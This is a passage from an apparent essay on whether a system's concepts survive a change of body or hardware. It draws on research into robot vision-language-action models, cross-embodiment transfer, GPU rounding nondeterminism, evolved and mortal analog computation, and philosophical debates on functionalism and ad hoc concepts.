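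## Giving a model a robot body, or a different one

Training a language model on pictures changed few of its answers to written questions, but training a vision-language model to move a robot has had much larger effects, including on knowledge unrelated to movement. This training produces a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

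### From words to movements

Developers start with a vision-language model and a collection of demonstrations, which people usually record by steering a robot by remote control. Each moment of a demonstration pairs a camera image and an instruction, such as "open the drawer", with the movement the robot made next. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, write a movement as seven numbers:

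a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, φ, θ, ψ, g)

The first three numbers give the distance the robot's hand moves in each direction, the next three give its rotation, and g, which is 0 or 1, opens or closes the gripper. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the recorded movements.

A vision-language model produces words, so it needs some way to produce numbers to control a robot. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common solutions. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, divides the range of each number into steps and assigns each step to a word fragment that the language model rarely uses. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a network called an action head, which turns the model's internal states into movements.

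With either solution, training usually changes the settings that store what the model learned from pictures and text. A neural network uses the same settings for many concepts, so practice with handles can damage what the model knew about traffic signs, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

### What OpenVLA lost

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, compared OpenVLA with PrismaticVLM, the vision-language model from which its developers built it. In a simulated scene, OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board that matched an instruction, such as the board with a star or the one with a sign for cloudy weather. PrismaticVLM saw the same scenes and answered in words whether the board was there, and whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right. Their success rates were:

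| What the boards showed | PrismaticVLM | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Odd and even numbers | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Laundry symbols | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Shapes | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Arrows | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Weather symbols | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Public information signs | 0.62 | 0.24 |

The two models' tests differed slightly because only OpenVLA had to move anything. But the researchers put the carrot where the robot could always grasp it, and OpenVLA did as well as PrismaticVLM on colours, so poor motor control probably doesn't explain the other gaps. If each scene had three boards, as the three possible answers suggest, OpenVLA did no better than chance in the last four rows. Kachaev and colleagues think OpenVLA kept its knowledge of colours because colours help a robot find things, and lost its knowledge of the signs because the robot data didn't contain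 them.

They also looked at the models' internal states for the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife" while the models viewed photographs. On a two-dimensional plot, the states formed three separate clusters in PrismaticVLM but overlapped in OpenVLA, which the researchers call a collapse. Squeezing thousands of dimensions into two can exaggerate such a change. In a more exact test, they trained a simple classifier to sort pictures into 100 categories using only a model's visual states. It was right 79.9% of the time with OpenVLA as released and 77.5% after further training on 1,400 demonstrations, a modest loss of 2.4 points. The test didn't include PrismaticVLM, so it doesn't measure the effect of the first and larger step, from words to movements.

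Hancock and colleagues found what looks like a much greater loss. OpenVLA scored zero on ten of 12 standard tests of answering questions about pictures, though PrismaticVLM had scored well above zero on all ten. On the English version of one test, the score fell from 66.2 to 0, but on the Chinese version it fell only from 55.7 to 43.0. English text had probably come to trigger movements instead of answers, since a model that had forgotten what the pictures showed would have failed in both languages. OpenVLA could no longer use some of its knowledge, much as the language models in the previous section didn't always apply their knowledge of which animals were mammals.

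### Erosion in π0

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, tracked the loss as it happened in π0 by training the model further on simulated household tasks. Every 5,000 steps, they took its internal states from the tenth of 18 layers, at the positions where it prepares a movement, and trained a small probe to match these states with the right written instructions. They then tested the probe on tasks it had not been trained on.

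Before the further training, the probe matched correctly 62.74% of the time. Its score dropped sharply early on, recovered partly and then declined again. π0 kept improving at the tasks it was being trained on, but its success at altered versions of those tasks rose and then fell. Ranking the six later checkpoints by the probe's score gives the same order as ranking them by success at the altered tasks, except that two neighbours are swapped (a rank correlation of 0.943). Six checkpoints are too few to show that the loss of structure caused the failures, but the result shows that a robot can improve at its task while its internal states contain less information about what the task is.

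Models also differ in which part robot training changes most. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenVLA with π0.5, the successor to π0. Robot training mostly reorganised the states for text in π0.5 and the states for images in OpenVLA. The researchers then blocked either the text or the images while the models generated movements. Without the text, π0.5 still completed at least 96% of tasks in three of four sets, but its success rate in the fourth fell from 93.5% to 39%. Without the images, it completed at most 4% of tasks in any set. OpenVLA failed every task without the text.

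This doesn't mean that π0.5 ignores its instructions, because text and images have already mixed in its earlier processing. When the researchers blocked that mixing instead, success in one set fell from 96% to 11.5%. Both models controlled a robot in the same simulated tasks, so the differences between them came from their design and training, not from the body.

### Ways to keep what the model knew

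Hancock and colleagues trained a vision-language model to describe robot movements in ordinary language, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". The model first named the next subtask, then gave a rough direction, and finally wrote the distances as text. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. After training, the model kept more than 85% of its original performance on tests that involve answering questions about pictures.

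For comparison, they trained a second version with ten rarely used word fragments in place of the digits 0 to 9. It kept about as much of its knowledge as the first, so the small corrections, rather than the ordinary wording, seem to have protected that knowledge. But it used the knowledge less well. One task was to pick up whatever lay above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, whom the model knew only from its earlier training. The version with ordinary digits succeeded in 60% of trials and the other in 30%. Writing out movements also has drawbacks. The model typically took about six seconds to generate each batch of movements, and it couldn't rotate the robot's hand.

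Other groups have changed the training in other ways. Grover and colleagues gave the model two vision networks, one frozen and one free to change. They also wrote movements as strings of digits, and drew half of each training batch from pictures with captions or questions. Kachaev and colleagues kept the vision networks trainable but anchored the model's states to those of a separate vision model that never changes. They did this by adding a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

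L = L_action + λ · L_align

L_action measures the errors in the predicted movements, and L_align gets larger as the model's states for an image become less similar to the other model's. The constant λ sets how much the similarity matters, and a value of 0.2 worked best. Xu and colleagues instead anchored only one component of each of π0's states to an encoding of the instruction, and left another free for details such as timing and the robot's geometry.

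| Change to the training | Tested on | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen vision network beside a trainable one (Grover and colleagues) | OpenVLA, four simulated tasks | 35.0% | 55.6% |
| Movements as strings of digits (same) | Same | 35.0% | 50.3% |
| Captions and questions mixed in (same) | Same | 35.0% | 51.1% |
| All three (same) | Same | 35.0% | 78.5% |
| Anchoring to a vision model (Kachaev and colleagues) | OpenVLA, reworded instructions | 74% | 83% |
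| Anchoring to the instruction (Xu and colleagues) | π0, four simulated tasks | 36.1% | 43.8% |

The three changes together also made OpenVLA much less sensitive to wording. When Grover and colleagues rephrased the instruction to pick up a can, the ordinary version's success rate fell from 37% to 12%, while the improved version's fell from 90% to 85%.

Protecting layers can also hurt performance. When Kachaev and colleagues froze OpenVLA's vision network during its final training, success fell to 5% or less in every test. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Scaling*, had better results from freezing the vision network and the lower half of the language layers at an earlier stage, while the model learned from several kinds of robot. They unfroze everything for the final training, and success rose by three to four percentage points on two benchmarks. Of the several kinds of data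 they tried mixing in, captions helped most, probably because a caption covers objects, their properties and their positions at once.

### A new body or narrow data

The changes in these models' concepts fit better with narrow training data than with any general effect of having a body. The improved models all control robots too, and they kept much more of their knowledge, so having a body can't be enough to cause the loss. π0 could already control robots when Xu and colleagues began their training, and it still lost some of its structure. OpenVLA lost the signs, which were missing from its robot data, but kept the colours, which it needed for its tasks.

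The damage seems to require both narrow data and a training method that can freely overwrite the model's settings. Hancock and colleagues used only robot data, with no captions or questions mixed in, yet both of their versions kept most of their existing knowledge. Anchoring limits the overwriting but doesn't replace missing experience. In the carrot test, it raised OpenVLA's score for colours from 0.69 to 0.82 and for shapes from 0.40 to 0.48, but didn't improve its scores for traffic signs, arrows or weather symbols.

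A robot doesn't seem to need to see things differently in order to act on them. *UniLatent* (2026) trained robot controllers on top of a general-purpose vision network that stayed frozen throughout, and they completed 89% to 97% of their tasks. OpenVLA did fail with a frozen vision network, but probably because the rest of the model had learned to work with that network in a different state.

A more direct test would be to train one copy of a vision-language model on robot demonstrations and another on equally repetitive questions about the same kitchen scenes. If both forgot the traffic signs, the forgetting would not depend on having a body. None of the experiments above included this control.

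Wang's theory doesn't predict this kind of forgetting, because in NARS a new gripper doesn't change unrelated concepts. Training a neural network to use a new gripper can damage unrelated concepts too, so Wang's conclusion also holds in a case his reasons don't cover. But that damage is a side effect of how engineers train networks, and they can largely prevent it.

### The same task with a different arm

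Many robot owners already have a trained controller and want to use it with other hardware. Cross-embodiment transfer means using what a system learned with one body to control a different one.

*UniLatent* (2026) tested this under favourable conditions. It trained controllers on 300 demonstrations of each of three tasks, recorded with a simulated Franka arm, and then ran them on two other arms, an xArm and a Sawyer. All three arms have seven joints and a gripper with two parallel fingers, and they take the same commands, which specify where the point between the fingertips should go and whether the gripper should open or close. A controller that learned its own way of processing images succeeded in 80% to 97% of attempts with the Franka arm, but in at most 5% with the others.

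The trouble was what the camera saw. It stood to one side, so the arm filled much of the picture, and a different arm made a familiar scene look unfamiliar. One might hope that a general-purpose vision network, which has seen millions of pictures, would treat the two arms as equivalent. The researchers tried this with the vision network DINOv2, and it helped only a little. They therefore rendered about 110,000 pairs of pictures in which two different arms held their fingertips in the same place in the same scene. They used these to train a vision network for the Franka arm, E_S, to agree with the frozen network for the other arm, E_T, by minimising

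L = ‖E_S(picture of the Franka arm) − E_T(matching picture of the other arm)‖²

A controller trained on the Franka demonstrations encoded by E_S could then run on the other arm using E_T, without any demonstrations from that arm.

| Task | Franka | xArm, one shared network | xArm, aligned | Sawyer, one shared network | Sawyer, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box lid | 97% | 40% | 93% | 16% | 81% |
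| Put a cup in a bowl | 89% | 3% | 65% | 0% | 51% |
| Push a ball into a goal | 93% | 11% | 89% | 1% | 77% |

On average, alignment raised success on the two new arms from 12% to 76%. So sharing a visual encoder wasn't enough, even for arms with similar grippers and identical commands. But most of what the controller had learned about lids, cups and balls was still usable once it could recognise the same situation with a different arm in the picture.

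The researchers transferred three tasks from a real xArm to a real Franka arm, using ten demonstrations of each task on the Franka. The Franka completed 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 of 30 when it learned from those demonstrations alone.

### From human hands to robot hands

People can demonstrate a task by hand much faster than by steering a robot. *LACE* (Jang, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vision network represents human and robot hands alike. The test used 100 photographs of each and compared the network's states at matching points, such as the two thumbs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.824 between two robot hands and 0.679 between two human hands, but only 0.473 between a human hand and a robot hand.

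They then trained the network to treat matching parts alike, using pictures from a single robot demonstration and a set of labelled human hands. The similarity between human and robot hands rose to 0.910. A single labelled picture of the robot hand was enough to reach 0.861. The robot had four fingers, so they left out the human little finger.

In the main test, a robot had to grasp an object after learning only from human demonstrations. It succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts with the original network and in 12 of 20 with the aligned one. When another object was present as a distraction, it succeeded in 0 and 13 of 20. But the controller only had to locate the hand and the object in the picture, and ready-made movements did the rest, so the robot learned from people where to reach but not how to grasp.

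Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs*, also tried to transfer movements. They combined a robot's own demonstrations with human demonstrations of objects or skills that were new to it, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with credit for partial progress. Simply mixing the data made the robot slightly worse with new objects, where it scored 12.0 without the human demonstrations and 8.0 with them. On new skills, which were opening and closing things, it scored 0 with the mixed data.

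Writing human and robot movements in one common format, based on the wrist and hand joints, raised the score for objects to as much as 27.2 but left the score for skills at 0. In one failure, the robot performed a pick-and-place movement it already knew when it should have opened something. The full method also trained the model's internal states to reflect the position of the wrist and fingertips in both human and robot hands, and gave the two kinds of hand a shared internal code for movements, with a separate decoder for each. The scores then rose to 51.8 for objects and 62.7 for skills. Without the shared code, the score for skills stayed at 0.

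### Reports from the robotics laboratories

The companies with the most robot data have also reported transfer. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, found that robots gained most from human videos when the model had first trained on many different tasks, scenes and robots. As this earlier training became more varied, the model's internal states for human and robot data became more alike, without any procedure to align them. This is evidence that such a procedure may matter less as robot data becomes more varied.

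Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the transfer of skills between a two-armed ALOHA robot, a pair of Franka arms and a humanoid. The ALOHA robot could perform tasks for which the data came only from the Franka arms, and vice versa. The humanoid performed skills that only other robots had demonstrated. Models trained on a single kind of robot did poorly on the same tests. According to *WLA³* (2026), Physical Intelligence's more recent model π0.7 can control a new kind of robot without further training.

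A model often still needs some examples from a new body. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that a small version of Google DeepMind's next model adapts to a new robot in a few hours with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors. The full model can control both grippers and five-fingered hands, with varying success. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives success rates of 89.6% for precise insertion with a gripper and, with a five-fingered hand, 92% for unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% for screwing one in. Because the tasks differ, these figures don't measure how much the hand itself matters.

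The latest version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out in November 2026 and also runs on both kinds of hand. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that its training included 5,000 hours of touch data shared across robots, so that one robot can apply what another has learned to tasks that are new to it.

### From the gripper to the suction pad

None of these experiments replaced a gripper with a suction pad. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, where they changed the gripper but not the arm. They trained models on three robots in simulated kitchens, then added 50 demonstrations per task from a new robot. The new robots included a Panda arm with a gripper from the earlier training and the same arm with a gripper the model had never encountered.

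They also trained the models to predict information that stays much the same from one robot to another: boxes around the relevant objects, descriptions such as "move left and down", and the path the hand would take across the picture. Each kind helped, and the paths helped most, especially with the unfamiliar gripper. With the familiar gripper, 3,000 demonstrations per task from other robots were often at least as good as 900 from the robot itself, but with the unfamiliar gripper, the model remained well behind. Changing the gripper therefore mattered a great deal, even though the arm was the same and both grippers had two fingers, which is a much smaller change than switching to a suction pad.

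These results suggest that the robot with the drawer should still recognise drawers and handles, unless the look of the pad confuses its vision, as a new arm did in *UniLatent*. The goal of an open drawer doesn't depend on the hand. The path towards the drawer should mostly carry over too, except for the last few centimetres.

The robot would have to relearn where to make contact, now that the front panel works better than the handle. It would also have to learn how hard to press and how to tell whether it has a firm hold.

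*Beyond Data Scaling* used a single "open or close" output for all its robots, because the command means much the same for every gripper, but kept separate outputs for arm joints that don't correspond across robots. A suction pad also has two states, on and off, so an engineer could connect it to the same output. The robot would then keep sending "close" at the handle, where the pad doesn't stick, as in the NARS example.

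Training on other robots can still greatly reduce the number of demonstrations a model needs to learn to control a new body. Yang and colleagues trained a model on one-armed and two-armed robots, then on a simulated humanoid it had never controlled. With a fifth of the humanoid's demonstrations, it succeeded at 49.5% of tasks. A similar model without the training on other robots reached 48.8% using all of the demonstrations.

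### What transfer proves about concepts

Failure to transfer is weak evidence that two robots have different concepts. In *UniLatent*, success on the new arms rose from 12% to 76% after the researchers matched the pictures, so the earlier failures didn't mean that the controller's knowledge of cups and bowls was specific to one arm. Yang and colleagues found that transfer can fail even when the robot stays the same. A model trained with one action head did well with that head but poorly with two others, because it had learned to represent movements in a form that only the first head could use. That failure isn't a sign of different concepts either, since a robot doesn't need a new concept of a cup when an engineer replaces the software that drives its motors.

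Success after alignment is better evidence, but it shows only that what was learned with one body can be used with another, given a suitable translation. It doesn't show that the two representations were already the same. Jang and colleagues had to specify which part of the robot hand was the thumb, and *UniLatent* needed thousands of pictures of two arms in matching positions. In both cases the experimenter supplied the correspondence, as with the networks that had to be shown the same cup. States that become alike during broad training, without labelled matches, are stronger evidence, though in that case a single model learned from both humans and robots.

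A robot can also succeed at a task without using the concept named in its instruction. When Shi and colleagues edited instructions, the models often focused on the right region of the picture but did not respond to small changes in meaning. A model trained on one drawer in one kitchen might reach for the same spot regardless of the instruction. An experimenter would have to vary the handles, the wording and the layout to show that the model understood "handle".

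Suppose the robot with the suction pad needs only a few demonstrations before it can open the drawer by its front panel. That would be successful transfer, and good evidence that the robot had kept what it knew about drawers. But because it didn't use the handle, we couldn't infer from its success whether its concept of a handle had survived. To find out, the experimenter would have to give it another task involving handles, such as pointing to the one that has come loose.

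## Moving a mind to other hardware

An engineer can replace a robot's host hardware, the computer that runs its program, without changing its camera or hand. This should matter less than any other change to the robot's body. Wang says the core of NARS doesn't depend on its host, and people who switch laptops expect much the same of ordinary programs.

### Why programs survive copying

In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Kleiner (2024) explains that programs can move between machines because of the instruction set, which specifies the operations a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers. A program is a sequence of these operations. Two processors may carry them out with very different circuits, but the program works on both if they follow the same specification. If the new machine has a different instruction set, software can usually translate the program.

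The copy behaves exactly like the original if every operation gives the same result on both machines and nothing depends on speed. A chess program that examines a million positions before each move will play the same moves on any computer, but one that searches for ten seconds may play better on a faster computer. Speed also matters to a robot, because if its arm moves a moment later, its camera records a different next picture.

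### Adding in a different order

Neural networks also depend on how a computer rounds. They add up very long lists of numbers, and the computer keeps only a fixed number of digits at each step, so the total can depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a language model is completing the sentence "Feynman was born in". The score for "Queens" is the sum 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004, which is exactly 1.016. The score for "New" is 1.01. (These scores are invented.)

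- Working from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. The same thing happens three more times, so "Queens" scores 1.00 and the model writes "New".
- Starting with the small numbers, the computer gets 0.016, and adding 1.00 gives 1.016, which rounds to 1.02. The model writes "Queens".

Every later word builds on that choice, so the two answers can drift far apart. With seven digits, both orders would give 1.016.

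Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split long sums into parts. The software chooses the split to suit the chip, so a different GPU often adds the numbers in a different order. Rounding can make the total depend on that order, especially in the common 16-bit format BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), adding 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 in BF16 gives about 1.008, but adding the 1 second gives exactly 1.

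### How much the answers change

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and how many questions the computer processed at once. The models always chose the most probable next word, so chance should have played no part. In BF16, more than 90% of one model's answers to 500 maths problems diverged at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

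Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three types of Nvidia GPU. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the model's text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems. Doing the arithmetic in FP32 cut this to about 0.5% or less. When the researchers also fixed the order of addition in the layers that do most of the arithmetic, those layers gave identical results on all three GPUs. The text still differed on only one problem in one of the 12 combinations, and the final answer to that problem was the same.

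They also examined why the texts diverge so often. At about 1% of positions, the best candidate for the next word was at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up. BF16 rounding typically shifted their relative probability by about 6%. A long answer contains many such near-ties, and a different choice at any one of them is enough to make the texts diverge.

A model's output can vary even when the hardware stays the same. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers asked a model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next word, and got 80 different texts. The first 102 words or word fragments were always the same, but then 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because the number of requests the server was handling at once varied, which changed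 how it split up the sums. With a fixed order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Queens is part of New York City, so the two versions agree about Feynman. But rounding can also change whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues gave models a 30-problem competition test, and in BF16 one model's score varied across the 12 set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or fewer than three problems. When they instead let the models choose words partly at random and averaged 64 attempts at each problem, the standard deviation across six set-ups was below 0.9 points for all four models, which is small enough to be chance. So rounding seems to affect which answer a model gives on a particular occasion, but to have little effect on how good it is at maths.

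This is weak evidence for a change of concept, because the learned numbers are the same on every GPU and the outputs diverge where the model was already almost undecided. A strict holist could still count the tiny differences in internal activity as a change of concept. Storing the learned numbers with fewer digits is a bigger change, because it alters every connection in the network, and coarse enough rounding would make the model classify things differently.

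Cooper and colleagues also found that some apparent differences between GPUs came from the prompt. One model's standard prompt included the date, so tests that ran past midnight used two different prompts. The date change alone made as many as 38% of problems look as if they depended on the GPU.

### A circuit that relied on its chip

In all these cases, engineers can remove the differences by fixing the arithmetic. They could not do this for a circuit that Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, produced in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how an evolutionary algorithm designed the circuit by trial and error on a real chip.

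The chip was a grid of simple cells, and a computer could set each cell's function and connections by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson used 100 cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, although each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, far too fast for one cell to time either tone.

The algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a complete circuit. It loaded every string onto the chip, played the tones and scored the output. It then bred the next generation mainly from the best strings, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other.

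To find which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as possible at a constant output. The circuit needed only 32. Some of these had no connection through which they could have affected the output, so they must have influenced their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but made errors when a light bulb warmed the chip or the laboratory windows let in cold air.

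Thompson then loaded the same 1,800 bits into a different part of the same chip, and the circuit's score fell by about 7%. A hundred more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type, and a digital simulation of it never worked.

The 1,800 bits were copied exactly, but they specified only part of the mechanism. The rest was in unrecorded physical properties of one patch of silicon, which the algorithm had used because nothing prevented it.

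### Learning that dies with its device

Thompson's circuit was a curiosity, but some engineers now want hardware of this kind. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a chip can save a lot of energy if its physics does the computation. For example, currents that flow into one wire add up without any digital arithmetic. The drawback is that no two components are made exactly alike.

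In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the result "mortal computation". A network that learns on such a chip adapts to that chip's quirks. In a passage that Kleiner quotes, Hinton writes that the learned parameters are "only useful for that specific hardware instance", so the computation "dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in Hinton's sense, because its knowledge can move to another machine.

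Several groups building such chips report this problem. Some use memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, so each can store one of a network's connection strengths, or weights. *OpenMENA* (2025) found that writing weights into memristors always leaves some error, and compensates by retraining other parts of the network with the chip running. *GHz spiking neuromorphic photonic chip with in-situ training* (2025) describes a chip that computes with light and is also trained in place, because weights from a simulation work much worse on the real device. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) presents on-chip learning as an advantage because the learned weights make up for the chip's fixed faults, but those weights won't suit the next chip, which will have different faults.

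Jin and Chaffey (2026), in *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, used a detailed simulation of an analog circuit to measure how much accuracy is lost when trained weights are copied into it. The task was to sort irises into three species from four measurements of each flower. Weights trained in ordinary software classified 90% of 30 test flowers correctly. They did about as well when copied into circuits with the mismatch expected for transistors of the simulated size. With about four times as much mismatch, which smaller transistors might have, the median fell to 76.7% and the worst circuit scored 53%. Jin and Chaffey then trained the four worst circuits further, each on its own hardware, and their scores rose from 53–63% to 88–96%.

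Retraining replaced the weights learned in software with new ones suited to each circuit's own transistors. With these weights, the circuits sorted flowers nearly as well as the software had. So a network can lose an ability when its parameters are copied unchanged to new analog hardware, and changing them can restore it.

Another solution is to train on several devices from the start. *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real memristors that responded to recordings of spoken digits. Only the final layer, which interpreted the responses, was trainable. After training on one of three sets of memristors, it was 28.2%, 67.8% or 81.8% accurate on a fourth set, depending on which set it had trained on. Training on all three raised its accuracy on the fourth set to 92.4%.

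Thompson had proposed a similar method, evolving circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures. A system trained this way can't come to rely on a quirk that only one of its devices has. Zhang and colleagues found that the method helped most when the new device was within the range of variation seen in training. Mortality therefore depends on how a system learned as well as on what it runs on.

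### Is software a new Cartesian mind?

Michael Timothy Bennett thinks that the whole idea of a mind made of software is a mistake. Descartes held that mind and body are separate substances that interact through the pineal gland in the brain. Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that AI researchers have repeated this theory, with software as the mind and an interpreter in place of the gland. The argument is roughly:

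1. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it.
2. Whether a system succeeds depends on what happens in its environment. If *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ the hardware and *f*₃ the environment, the outcome is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)).
3. Changing *f*₂ can therefore change the outcome even if *f*₁ stays the same.
4. So a claim about how intelligently a system will behave can't rest on *f*₁ alone.

Bennett's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that researchers had thought was as intelligent as any agent could be. AIXI gives more weight to simpler explanations, but simplicity depends on the abstract machine used to measure it, and later work showed that whether AIXI is optimal depends on the choice of machine. Bennett concludes that Hinton's immortal computations "do not exist and never have", because software is only a configuration of hardware. Ororbia goes further in *NeuroAI and Beyond*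 (2026), arguing that AI research should concentrate on computation that is inseparable from its physical substrate.

A functionalist can accept all four of Bennett's steps, because functionalism is about *f*₂(*f*₁), the program as it runs, and not about a file on a disk. Unlike Descartes, who thought that a mind could exist without a body, a functionalist can hold that a program needs a machine to compute. Functionalists claim that another machine can have the same organisation, if necessary with different software to make up for the different hardware. Clark makes the same claim about bodies in his extended functionalism.

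Bennett is closer to this view than the comparison with Descartes suggests. His alternative describes a system by its inputs and outputs, and he likens part of that alternative to functionalist explanations of the human mind.

For ordinary digital copying, Bennett's argument is correct but changes little. If a physically different computer carries out the same operations with the same timing, *f*₂(*f*₁) is the same. In the GPU case, he is right that nobody can predict a model's exact words from its weights alone. The functionalist has to say how similar two computations must be to count as the same. The evidence that average ability hardly changes is a good reason not to require identical digits.

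Thompson's circuit is Bennett's best case, since anyone who thought the 1,800 bits were the whole circuit would have been wrong about what it would do elsewhere. But it doesn't refute functionalism, because the bits were an incomplete description of the circuit's organisation, and an engineer could build a conventional circuit that uses a clock to distinguish the same two tones. The function can move to other hardware if it consists only of telling the tones apart, but if it includes the detailed way the original circuit did this, perhaps only that chip could have it. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) similarly concludes that neural computation can occur in many materials, but that designers have to choose the computation with the material in mind.

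Kleiner argues that functionalism itself leads to mortal computation, at least for consciousness. A program consists of operations from an instruction set, so any system that performs the same computation must be able to perform those operations. Some conscious animals presumably can't. If consciousness is a computation they share with other conscious beings, it can't be a program. The claim about operations is the weak step, because a simple mechanical adding machine can add 2 and 3 without being able to run a processor's other instructions, and most people would say it does the same sum as a laptop. Kleiner can reply that these are different computations with the same result, but a functionalist need not define mental states so finely. Kleiner also leaves open whether an ordinary computer could realise a mortal computation.

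### When the hardware matters

Moving a system to other hardware affects its concepts only if the move changes the system's computation in a way that alters how it classifies things or what it infers about them. A language model that writes "New York City" on one GPU and "Queens, New York" on another has shown no such change. The memristor system recognised only 28.2% of spoken digits on new devices with the same learned parameters, so it had largely lost the ability to tell the digits apart.

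A robot could have the same problem. If its controller learned on one analog chip and an engineer copied the weights to another chip of the same model, the robot might start to confuse handles with hinges, even with the same camera and gripper. Wang's claim about NARS allows for this, because the claim covers only bodies that let the program use its formal language in full. A chip that gets the program's arithmetic badly wrong doesn't meet that condition.

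## Context and deployment settings

A robot can use a concept differently in different settings even when its body stays the same. In the kitchen it looks for a handle to open something, and in the workshop it looks for one to pick up a hammer. If concepts vary a lot between settings, a small difference after a change of body may be only weak evidence that the new body changed the concept.

### Using part of a concept at a time

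Because NARS uses only some of a concept's links at a time, Wang accepts that the meaning of a term changes from one situation to the next, "though not arbitrarily". Suppose the robot's concept of a handle again has ten links, and the robot does two tasks with the same hand, learning nothing new between them. Opening a drawer uses two of the concept's four image patterns, all three links to grasping and pulling, and "drawer". Labelling a photograph uses all four image patterns and "drawer". The two tasks use eight links in total but share only three, an overlap of 0.38.

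In a language model, the surrounding text changes how each word is represented. The model starts with a fixed list of numbers for each word, then mixes in numbers from the words before it. Suppose the mix is 60% the word's own numbers and 40% the previous word's. If "handle" is (2, 0), "drawer" is (0, 2) and "hammer" is (0, −2), then "handle" becomes (1.2, 0.8) in "drawer handle" and (1.2, −0.8) in "hammer handle". These numbers are invented, and real models repeat the mixing over dozens of layers with thousands of numbers per word. The weights that control the mixing do not change with the text.

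### Whether concepts have a stable core

In 1983 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou described ad hoc categories, which people make up for a purpose, such as foods to eat on a diet. He found that they have better and worse examples, as common categories like "bird" do. Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) suggested in *Ad hoc cognition* that people construct every concept anew each time they use it, and that the stability of concepts may be an illusion. On this view, someone choosing a pet and someone wondering what can fly have different concepts of a bird.

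Taken literally, this view makes simple reasoning hard to explain. For example, we can infer that an object is steel from "every handle in this kitchen is steel" and "this object is a handle in this kitchen" only if "handle" means the same in both premises. Casasanto and Lupyan can reply that the two concepts are similar enough, since they think all communication is just "good enough". But they would then have to explain what makes two concepts similar, and so would face the objections Fodor and Lepore raised against holists.

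Mazzone and Lalumera (2010), in *Concepts: Stored or created?*, argue that we don't have to choose between the two. They hold that a pattern of features qualifies as a concept to the extent that it is general and shared, and that people add whatever details suit the occasion to this stable core. In their view, the evidence for flexibility helps explain how people get from the core to a suitable representation, but doesn't show that there is no core.

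Part of this dispute is about whether "concept" should refer to what a thinker stores or to what the thinker builds from it on a particular occasion. The two are easy to tell apart in a language model, because the weights stay the same while the activations change with every sentence. Experiments can't settle which one to call a concept, but they can measure how much the versions built on different occasions have in common.

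People's concepts can differ after brief experience. *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity* (Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek, 2026) describes a study of how Greek and English speakers judge time. English speakers, who talk about duration mostly as length, watched lines grow and thought that the longer ones had taken more time. Greek speakers, who talk about duration more as an amount, watched containers fill and thought that the fuller ones had taken more time. After exposure to metaphors that describe duration as an amount, English speakers misjudged the containers in the same way.

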